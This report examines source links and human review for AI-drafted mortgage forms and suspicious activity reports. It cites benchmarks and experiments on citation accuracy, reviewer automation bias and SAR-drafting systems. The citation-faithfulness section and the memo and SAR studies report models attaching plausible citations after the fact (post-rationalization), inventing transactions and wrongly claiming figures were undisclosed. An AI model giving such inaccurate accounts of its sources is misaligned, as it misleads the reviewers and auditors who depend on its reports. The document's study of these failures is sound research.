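The brokerage, the lender and the software supplier may each keep logs in a different format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for exchanging such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter or one version of a form field. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

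The standard also names the relations between them, which fit Osei's salary as follows:

| Relation | In Osei's file |
|---|---|
| Usage | The drafting run used both letters |
| Generation | The drafting run generated the value 46,500 |
| Association | The model had a role in the drafting run, and Nair in the edit |
| Derivation | The value 48,200 derives from the November letter |
| Delegation | Nair acted on behalf of the brokerage |

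In PROV, the sealed record can be a bundle, an entity with its own history, so the lender can see who sealed it and when.

PROV defines responsibility too broadly to settle who is liable. A grammar checker can count as an agent in the writing of a document. Under PROV, a party that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. This describes the brokerage fairly well but doesn't divide the blame between it and Nair.

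The distinction between usage and derivation is more useful here. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Painting the picture used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the drafting run used both of Osei's letters, because both were in the model's input, but the draft salary came from only one. Software can log usage automatically, since it has a copy of everything it sent to the model. Derivation depends on what happened inside the model, and PROV does not specify how to establish it.

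### How often links are supported

*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which describes an AI agent for sustainable finance, makes the same distinction between supported and faithful links and adds that each kind must point to a document the system retrieved.

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Some later tests in finance did not assess links. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), for example, asked models for their sources but did not check whether the sources were right.

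Long and colleagues compared the paragraphs GPT-4o cited with those experts had marked as evidence. GPT-4o found 75% of the marked paragraphs, but only about 47% of the paragraphs it cited were among them. Some of the others may also have been relevant, so the second figure probably slightly understates its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that models were good at citing the right page of a financial report but struggled to cite the right block within it. On a dense balance sheet, a reviewer given only a link to the page still has much of the searching to do.

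*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average 41 pages and come from seven fields, including business and finance. The model has to answer each question and mark the region of the page that contains the evidence. The researchers identified the necessary evidence by masking each piece in turn and keeping those that a strong model could not answer without. Their strict score counts a response only if both the answer and the cited region are right.

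| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Strict score, % of questions | Needed pages cited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, best open model | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but it is not exactly the share of right answers with wrong links because the columns use different scales. Imprecise boxes don't explain the gap. Across the analysed models, they accounted for at most 5% of failures, while citing the wrong page or element accounted for 35% to 52%. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave the correct hourly rates for the optional years of a contract but linked them to a different pricing table, which listed $145 where the answer was $170. A reviewer who opened that link would probably think the answer was wrong and might change it to match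 the table.

Halving the number of pixels in the images also lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score from 72.3 to 66.8 and its strict score from 22.5 to 11.8. Poor scans of payslips might therefore damage the links more than the figures, leaving the reviewer with less warning of errors. The open models also received smaller images than some of the commercial ones, so the table may exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

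AI systems wrote the questions and judged the answers, although experts who reviewed samples of 200 found the questions sound and gave similar marks. The models are from spring 2026 or earlier. The test also requires the model to find the evidence itself, which is harder than choosing from numbered fragments. Anthropic reports that its feature had higher recall and precision than prompting in its own tests, but nobody seems to have independently measured it on financial documents.

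Luo and colleagues evaluated whole investment memos, which are closer to what a submitter signs. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official company documents. They then extracted 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents. Depending on the agent, the documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim, because each memo has about 50 to 60 claims.

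A submitter shouldn't treat a 98% accuracy rate per statement as a 98% chance that the document is free of errors. Codex, OpenAI's agent, made 63 claims a memo with an error rate of 1.77%, and 37% of its memos contained at least one error. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a memo with *n* claims and an error rate of *p* would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 68% for Codex. Its errors instead clustered, with an average of three in each memo that had any. This helps reviewers slightly, because finding one error in a memo gives them a reason to look for others.

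### How often links are faithful

A person can check whether a cited passage supports a statement by reading it, but checking faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on that passage, requires an experiment on the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model produces an answer from what it learned in training, then attaches a passage that seems to fit.

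Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a stricter control. Their main test had three steps:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one of them after each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and run the question again.
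3. They check whether the citation for that sentence has moved to the altered passage, although the original passage is still there.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

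Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, moved its citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the statements in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%, though their counts for this model add up to 170 of 1,987 statements, or 8.6%. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further to find correct answers did no better. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

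These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two experiments used different models and counting methods. The earlier one counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model repeated itself.

What a moved citation proves is also debatable. The altered passage does contain part of the claim, and the model may have used the right passage the first time. Conversely, a model could answer from memory and never move its citation to the planted words. The rates are therefore best read as a measure of how easily matching words can move a link away from its real source. This matters in practice for financial files, where the same number often appears in several places without anyone planting it. Osei's £48,200, for example, might be in a letter, a tax form and an old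 application.

None of these question sets covers finance, and the model is small, so rates for a large commercial model reading mortgage files could be quite different.

A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the statement changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) scores this as the probability that the model makes the claim with the document present minus the probability with it removed. In its example, a compliance decision that cites paragraph 7 passes only if removing that paragraph changes the decision. If the model writes £48,200 in all 20 runs with the letter and in none without it, the score is 1. But if a tax form in the file has the same figure, the link to the letter could score zero even if the model had used the letter. The test also takes several extra runs for every link, so a firm would probably run it on a sample.

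Some systems write a statement first and then search for a matching passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that the most similar passage is not always the best evidence. Such a link can reflect how the model reached the statement only by luck, because the software had no information about that when it chose the passage.

A supported link is enough for a submitter who only wants to know whether Osei earns £48,200. Faithfulness matters when someone later asks how the figure got onto the form. An unfaithful link gives the auditor a false account of where the figure came from, and if its system is guessing, a brokerage would want to know before the next application. For simple fields, this problem can be avoided if the model selects a fragment of the source and ordinary code copies the number out of it, so that the value on the form demonstrably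 came from there.

### What a correct link leaves out

Links can't expose an omission, such as the car loan missing from Webb's form. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in drafts by Codex, which claimed 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. In a memo on Home Depot, it reported sales growth at comparable stores as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave a rise of 0.8%. Such a claim has no source fragment to link to, so the reviewer has to search the whole file.

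The software could also list the source fragments that no statement links to, such as a regular payment of £190 to a finance company, and prompt the reviewer to account for them. The list would need good filters, since most lines in a bank statement have nothing to do with the form.

The source may be false. If Osei had forged the employer's letter, the system would still link to it, the check would pass and the hash would match. The hash proves only that nobody has changed the letter since the software recorded it, so someone would have to ring the employer to detect the forgery.

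Finally, a draft can draw a wrong conclusion from true facts. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos for Luo and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing. Both figures were real, so a link would have led to a real number that the memo had misinterpreted. Webb's £3,700, which includes overtime, has the same problem. Links help less as a statement moves further from its source. The sentence "the applicant's income is stable" could link to three payslips that agree with each other, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether three months are enough. The practitioner also found claims about events after the reporting period, which the checker tended to label unverified because nothing in the documents contradicted them.

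### Storage, confidentiality and rerunning a draft

Storage is the smaller cost. A 60-page file at 200 kilobytes a page takes 12 megabytes, so a brokerage with 24,000 applications a year would store about 290 gigabytes of documents, which fits on one ordinary disk. Hashes and logs add little. The total grows quickly only if the system saves the file's full text each time it fills in a field. With 3,000 characters a page and a hundred fields, that adds 18 megabytes per application, which the firm can avoid by saving the fragment identifiers instead.

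Source links make it harder to keep a client's information confidential. Osei's bank statements show where he shops, and perhaps his medical bills or union membership. A source-linked record makes these details easier to search and gives more people a reason to open them, including the lender and possibly the software supplier. The brokerage could show the lender only the fragments that the form links to, which would protect Osei's privacy but prevent the lender from noticing a loan that the draft left out.

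Hashing the employer's letter doesn't do much to hide the salary either. Anyone who knows the letter's standard wording could compute the hash for every salary from £10,000 to £200,000 in about a second and see which one matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but the auditor then needs the key. If the brokerage deletes the letter, the hash is useful only to someone who still has a copy.

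A firm that saves space by keeping only the inputs may be unable to reproduce the output when an auditor asks for it. In principle, rerunning the model should give the same output if the weights, prompt and documents are the same and the model always picks its most likely next word. Khan and Bhuyan rely on this to work out part of their control without running it, which they could do because they held the weights of the open model they used. A brokerage that rents a model does not hold the weights, and the supplier may retire the version. Many systems also choose words partly at random, as in the tests by Ma and colleagues and Long and colleagues. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can change a word, and then the rest of the sentence.

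The brokerage should therefore save the draft exactly as Nair saw it. Rerunning the system is still useful for finding recurring faults. If the auditor runs Osei's file 50 times and the system picks the older letter in 20 of them, the brokerage has a fault that probably affects other applicants, whatever happened on the morning of 2 December.

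## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Nair caught the outdated salary on Daniel Osei's form by opening the link and noticing the date on the letter. To measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes, researchers plant errors in AI output and count how many the reviewers miss. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on mortgage forms, advice reports or tax returns, so the evidence comes mostly from medicine, company reports and general-knowledge questions.

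Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It also existed in medicine before language models. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

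### How many planted errors reviewers catch

The experiment closest to a submitter's position is by Biro and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four drafts contained a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not fix the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35% (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

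Twenty doctors are a small sample. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a task that resembles checking a form. The workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and were asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same tables. They scored each person on seven values, four of them wrong.

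| Planted error | Nearest equivalent in the mortgage files | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | A misread digit on a payslip | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | Osei's salary from the older letter | 77% |
| A number that breaks a definition | Webb's overtime counted as basic pay | 31% |

These reviewers had the table and the definitions on the same screen as the value, which is equivalent to having a source link always open. Most still missed the errors they could catch only by applying a rule. This finding is unfavourable to Webb, because the payslip would have shown the case handler £600 of overtime but not that this lender excludes it.

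Reviewers spent almost the same time on wrong values as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and the same time whether or not they judged the value correctly. The viewing time recorded in an audit trail is therefore weak evidence that someone checked a field properly, although a two-second approval would still be good evidence that they didn't.

These catch rates are probably higher than a brokerage should expect, because more than half of the scored values were wrong and people miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A trained case handler might still catch more than the online workers did, because the handler knows more about payslips than they knew about emissions.

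Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

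**More accurate systems.** In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a more accurate AI system put in less effort and made worse assessments than those with a less accurate one, presumably because they trusted it more. Beck and colleagues looked for a similar effect by making the first three values either all right or all wrong. This made no difference to how people handled the next seven. Three screens may be too few to make anyone complacent, so this result limits Dell'Acqua's finding without contradicting it. A case handler who has seen 500 correct forms in a row is more like Dell'Acqua's recruiters than the people in Beck's experiment.

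*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) found that loan staff were also poor at spotting forgeries. Three experienced underwriters or loan processors judged 132 financial PDFs without knowing that an AI tool had altered identity details in them. They raised a concern that matched an edit in only 14 cases (10.6%). All 14 involved identifiers that disagreed with each other, and nobody spotted an edit from the look of the page. The study had only three reviewers, and its authors work for a company that sells fraud detection. Still, software can easily compare identifiers, which would leave staff free to phone the employer.

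### Which safeguards help

Source links help modestly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI system. The response was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. The study measured how often people ended up with the correct answer.

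| Response includes | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The share of wrong AI answers that people rejected rose by ten percentage points when the answers included sources, but adding an explanation removed most of that gain. Rejection rates were low overall, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. People clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, but sources still made them more confident in their final answers, including when the AI was wrong.

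In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, by contrast, 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and only three opened none (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that experiment, although they did in Kim's. Warren's participants probably opened the evidence more often because a click revealed the passage itself, whereas Kim's participants had to go to a website and find the relevant part. If so, a drafting system should show the payslip lines beside the field. However, there is little evidence for any particular layout, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes that the best way to present sources is still unclear.

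*HoT* (2025) tested responses that highlighted the facts supporting an answer. People checked these responses about a quarter faster (47 seconds compared with 62) and were better at recognising correct answers, but the highlights also tended to make them believe wrong answers. A highlighted passage may look as though someone has already checked it.

Longer reasoning from the model doesn't seem to solve the problem of reviewers missing AI errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI output sharply reduced the benefit that doctors got from the system, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The riskiest statements in a financial document would then be those like "the applicant's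 income is stable", where links to sources help least.

Warnings can make people distrust correct output as well as errors. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions on 400 people. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

In the best-known test of a forced delay, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to decide for themselves first, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) argues against assuming that the effect carries over to professional accountants, because mandatory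 checks can take up scarce time, become a formality or make people more attached to an initial mistake.

Beck and colleagues found that reviewers flagged fewer errors when they also had to enter the correct value for each one. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%) because they also raised fewer false alarms, but the difference in accuracy disappeared in the full statistical model. Missing a real error usually does more harm than checking a correct value twice, so requiring corrections seems a bad choice for a mortgage form. The same concern applies to the drafting system described earlier, which holds an edited value until the reviewer selects a new source fragment. That rule is worth keeping for the audit trail, but selecting a fragment should take one click, and reviewers should be able to flag a value without correcting it.

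Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no measurable difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so a firm that assigns reviewing to its keenest AI users may miss more errors.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is a common safeguard in finance, but few experiments have tested it with language-model drafts. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated cockpit. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction and to miss an event that the automation failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. A second reviewer who sees the same draft and knows that a colleague has approved it may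 add little.

The second reviewer could also be software. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real. Every system had the most trouble with real cases that the brief misdescribed.

Public court records show that lawyers have failed to catch AI errors in their own filings. One tracker has counted 2,203 court cases in which AI hallucinations came up, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Some of these filings came from people without lawyers. The count also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many fabrications went unnoticed. But the cases do show that the risk of sanctions has not made everyone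 check the documents they file.

After reviewing 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued more broadly in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems appear legitimate. The later experiments suggest his first claim is too sweeping. Reviewers caught about four in five of the simple errors in Beck's experiment, and human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare. Green also proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it, and the later results strengthen the case for that. Manheim and Homewood similarly call for a substantive argument that a particular arrangement gives the person effective control.

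### Accountants using AI in their daily work

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie (2025) studied accountants who used generative AI at work. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. They also surveyed 277 accountants, about 10% of whom used AI daily, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

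PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that accountants who used AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about 3.5 hours a week. They supported 55% more clients a week and logged 21% more billable hours. Their firms finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their general ledgers were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts used to classify transactions.

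The software gave each suggested classification a confidence score, and experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low. According to the researchers, quoted in CFO Dive, less experienced staff "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low" or underuse good suggestions. Experienced accountants also used AI more for simple classification and less for complex work such as accruals, which record income and costs before the cash moves, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

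The study cannot show how many errors nobody noticed. If the software classified a laptop as office supplies and the accountant accepted it, the ledger looks the same as it would if the entry were right. A more detailed ledger isn't necessarily more accurate, because spreading transactions over more accounts counts as detail even if some are in the wrong place. An intervention also doesn't prove that the accountant's choice was better than the software's. To check, someone would have to reclassify a sample of invoices without seeing either answer.

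The firms also chose whether to use AI, and better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt it, which could explain some of the gains. To address this, Choi and Xie planned a randomised experiment with about 300 accountants, according to its registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024). In a pilot, accountants with AI were faster and classified transactions more accurately than those without. The registration, last updated in April 2025, contains no results from the planned experiment.

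### Checking a form with 120 fields

If an AI system fills in a form with 120 fields and gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or 91%. This calculation treats errors as independent. The 2% rate is an assumption, as are the catch rates below.

Suppose a document has 120 fields, each with a 2% chance of containing an error. If a reviewer checks 30 of them and catches 90% of the errors there, the error rate in those fields falls to 0.2%. The other 90 stay at 2%, so the chance that the document still contains an error is 1 − (0.98⁹⁰ × 0.998³⁰), or 85%. If the reviewer checks all 120 fields at the same catch rate, the chance is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰, or 21%.

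| Review | Average errors left per form | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 91% |
| A quarter of fields, 90% caught | 1.86 | 85% |
| Every field, 90% caught | 0.24 | 21% |
| Every field, 31% caught | 1.66 | 81% |

The last row uses the catch rate for definition errors in Beck's experiment. To get the chance of an error below 5%, a reviewer would have to check every field and catch about 98% of the errors.

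Errors in real drafts tend to cluster, as they did in the investment memos that Luo and colleagues tested. Fewer forms would therefore contain errors than the table suggests, but those forms would contain more errors each.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises researchers that checking a 25% sample is enough for most purposes when a tool extracts data directly from papers. A researcher with thousands of data points may be able to tolerate a few wrong ones, but a submitter attests to each form separately. Partial checking makes more sense if the reviewer picks the fields that matter most. Checking 30 such fields, including income, debts and the property's value, cuts the chance of an error among them from 45% to 6%.

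Time is the main obstacle to checking everything. Once used to the task, Beck's reviewers averaged 48 seconds per value, so 120 fields would take 96 minutes. Webb's case handler had twelve minutes for the whole file, or six seconds per field. Good source links would speed up checking, but probably not by the factor of eight the handler would need.

### People make errors too

Defenders of AI drafting can object that these experiments compare reviewers with perfection, when the realistic alternative is a tired person filling in 120 fields by hand. The evidence partly supports them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts with no planted errors, which found six omissions and one fabrication. Doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that many of the omissions were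 minor. Five of the six doctors removed the fabrication, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students' work contained about as many hallucinations when they used a legal research tool that retrieves its sources as when they used no AI. It contained more when they used a general reasoning model.

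Even at equal error rates, the risks might differ because a person's mistakes are more scattered. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found more systematic errors when people corrected machine suggestions than when they worked alone. A tired clerk might misread overtime on a few forms, while a drafting system could misread it on every payslip with the same layout. The system's error could harm many more applicants, but it is also easier to find and fix once someone looks for it.

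A submitter could also send the AI's draft unreviewed. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combinations did worse on decisions and better at creating content. Submitting a document involves both, since the draft is content and the approval is a decision. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, but one newer trial fits the pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fifty doctors scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model's help and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Diagnosis from a written case favours the model, because everything it needs is on the page. A mortgage file may omit an important fact, and a model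 can't ring the employer unless someone has set it up to do so.

To settle the question for mortgage forms, a brokerage could assign real files at random to four groups:

- A case handler fills in the form alone.
- A case handler fills it in and a colleague reviews it.
- AI drafts the form and a case handler reviews it.
- AI drafts the form and nobody reviews it.

A separate team, not told which group each form came from, would then check every file with no time limit and count the remaining errors by type and by how much they would have changed the loan. The case handlers would need to have their normal caseload and the system to make errors at its natural rate, and the trial would have to run long enough for the handlers' attention to fade. The unreviewed forms would be used only for measurement, and the lender would receive a checked version.

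Telling a 21% chance of error from a 30% chance would take about 370 forms per group by the usual statistical standards, and somewhat more in practice because forms by the same person tend to resemble each other. A brokerage that sends 2,000 applications a month would have enough files within a month or two. The separate team would be the main expense, because its members would have to read all 60 pages of each file.

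## Suspicious activity reports drafted by AI

A brokerage could run that trial because most fields on a mortgage form have a right answer. A suspicious activity report (SAR) is harder to check. A US financial firm files one to tell the government that it suspects money laundering, fraud or another crime, and rarely learns whether its suspicion was correct. The customer never sees the report, so can't correct it. US firms filed about 4.6 million SARs in the 2023 fiscal year, and the most laborious part of each is writing several paragraphs of prose, so banks have a reason to try language models.

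### What a bank has to report

Suspicious activity reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks, casinos, money transmitters, securities brokers, mutual funds, insurers and some lenders have to file them, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN issued jointly with four banking agencies.

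Under 31 CFR 1020.320, a bank must report activity involving at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. "Reason to suspect" is an objective test, so a bank can break the rule even if none of its employees noticed anything.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect by then, it can take up to 30 more days to identify one. Under the supervisors' examination manual, the first 30 days start when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something, not when software flags a transaction. The supervisors presumably had human review in mind. If an AI system does the review, a cautious bank would count from when the system reaches its conclusion, even if an analyst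 reads it a week later.

The form has fields for the subject, the dates, the type of activity and the bank's contact details, followed by a free-text narrative. The narrative should explain who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. The bank must keep a copy of the report and its supporting documents for five years. The regulation treats those documents as if the bank had filed them with the report, so investigators can ask for them later. Source links would help because the list of linked fragments is a good start on the supporting file. The regulation dates from the 1990s and doesn't address whether a discarded AI draft belongs in that file.

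### How an AI system drafts the narrative

The final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes by FinCEN's estimate, according to Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, who built a system to shorten them. It works in six steps:

1. Software collects the alert, the transactions, the account details and the customer's identity records and converts them to a standard format.
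2. A separate model masks names and other sensitive details before an outside language model receives the data.
3. Classifiers estimate which crimes fit the facts, such as elder fraud. A planning agent then starts specialist agents, which examine things like payment frequency or high-risk countries, while another agent searches news and sanctions lists.
4. A language model writes the narrative from these findings, with the names restored.
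5. A checking agent compares the amounts, dates and identities with the original data and flags any that disagree.
6. An investigator edits the draft, and the system stores the edits to improve later ones.

The designers first tried the simpler method of giving the raw case data to a general model such as GPT-4 or Claude 3. This worked for simple cases, but on complicated ones the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add information, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

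Naik and colleagues asked six experienced investigators at an unnamed financial technology company to rate the finished system's drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. They divided these averages by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and the time saving was around 61%. These percentages are rescaled ratings, not measurements. The lowest possible rating would become 20%, and 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. The paper doesn't report how long the investigators took with and without a draft, or how many false statements they found. It leaves comprehensive audit trails for each agent to future work, though a bank would want them before it filed anything.

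*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports error rates for a related task, deciding which money-laundering alerts to escalate. A language model working alone had an 11% rate of wrong amounts, thresholds or timelines, and a 14% rate of invented or misquoted policy. Giving it retrieved evidence cut these rates to 6% and 5%. Adding automated checks, including tests of whether the decision changed when the evidence did, cut them to 3% and 2%. If the 3% rate held for SAR narratives, a bank drafting 1,000 a month would still have about 30 with a wrong amount, threshold or timeline for its analysts to find.

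Subtler errors may survive such checks. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that one financial institution used to identify money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. Even with restrictive prompts and periodic human review, its narratives occasionally misrepresented the evidence in plausible ways. A review of this research, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), recommends testing such systems for completeness, fidelity to the evidence, usefulness to analysts and automation bias as well as accuracy. The investigators rated Co-Investigator AI on completeness and usefulness, but those ratings are only opinions.

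### Six cash deposits

US banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 by one person in one business day. Splitting the money up to avoid that report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money is honest. Suppose a bank's software flags Marcus Hale, who owns a car wash, after these deposits in August 2026:

| Date | Branch | Cash deposited |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Elm Street | $9,500 |
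| 4 August | Harbor | $9,400 |
| 6 August | Elm Street | $9,600 |
| 10 August | Station Avenue | $9,300 |
| 12 August | Harbor | $9,700 |
| 14 August | Elm Street | $9,400 |

An AI system drafts this sentence: "Between August 3 and August 14, Hale deposited $56,900 in cash in six transactions at three branches, keeping each below $10,000 to avoid a currency transaction report."

The dates link to the first and last rows. The total needs links to all six amounts and to the addition, and the number of branches needs links to all six rows. A reviewer can confirm these parts in under a minute. Nothing in the table supports the last part, about Hale's motive. FinCEN states that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, because the bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the rule.

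In this case the bank has one. On 3 August a teller noted that Hale had put $11,200 on the counter and taken back $1,700 when she mentioned the report. The draft should link to her note, describe what he did, and say that the deposits *appear* designed to avoid the report, since the bank can't know that they were. If the system linked the whole sentence to the six rows, the sentence would look well sourced but would omit the teller's note, which is the best evidence.

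The draft also omits a $52,000 wire that Hale sent on 17 August to a company that had opened its account two weeks earlier. No link could reveal the omission, because the alert covered 3 to 14 August and the software retrieved only those dates. The report would therefore leave out where the money went, and an investigator searching FinCEN's database for the company's name would not find this report. Listing the source fragments that no statement uses helps with mortgage files, but it would not help here because the wire was never among the fragments. The bank would have to retrieve a longer period by default or have an analyst look at the whole account.

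Strict sourcing rules can even cause omissions. *SCAFDS* (2026) describes a design for detecting fraud between banks that uses a method called SHAP to calculate how much each transaction contributed to the fraud score. The design suppresses any statement about a transaction whose contribution falls below a set level. This should reduce fabrication, but a score built to detect structuring might give little weight to an ordinary-looking wire. A similar rule would then delete any sentence the model wrote about the $52,000.

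Omissions can also harm innocent customers. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $35,000 from the Dehko family, who ran a grocery in Michigan and often deposited less than $10,000 in cash. They explained that their insurance covered cash losses only up to that amount, and the government later dropped the case and returned the money. A letter from an insurer could easily be in a customer's file but not reach the model that drafts the report.

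### Who answers for the report

The bank has the duty to file. It must also designate at least one person, usually called the BSA officer, to run its day-to-day compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. In a typical large bank, an analyst closes Hale's alert or passes it on, an investigator writes the narrative, and the BSA officer or a committee decides whether to file. The supplier of the drafting software has no filing duty for Hale's account, although the bank may have a contractual claim against the supplier.

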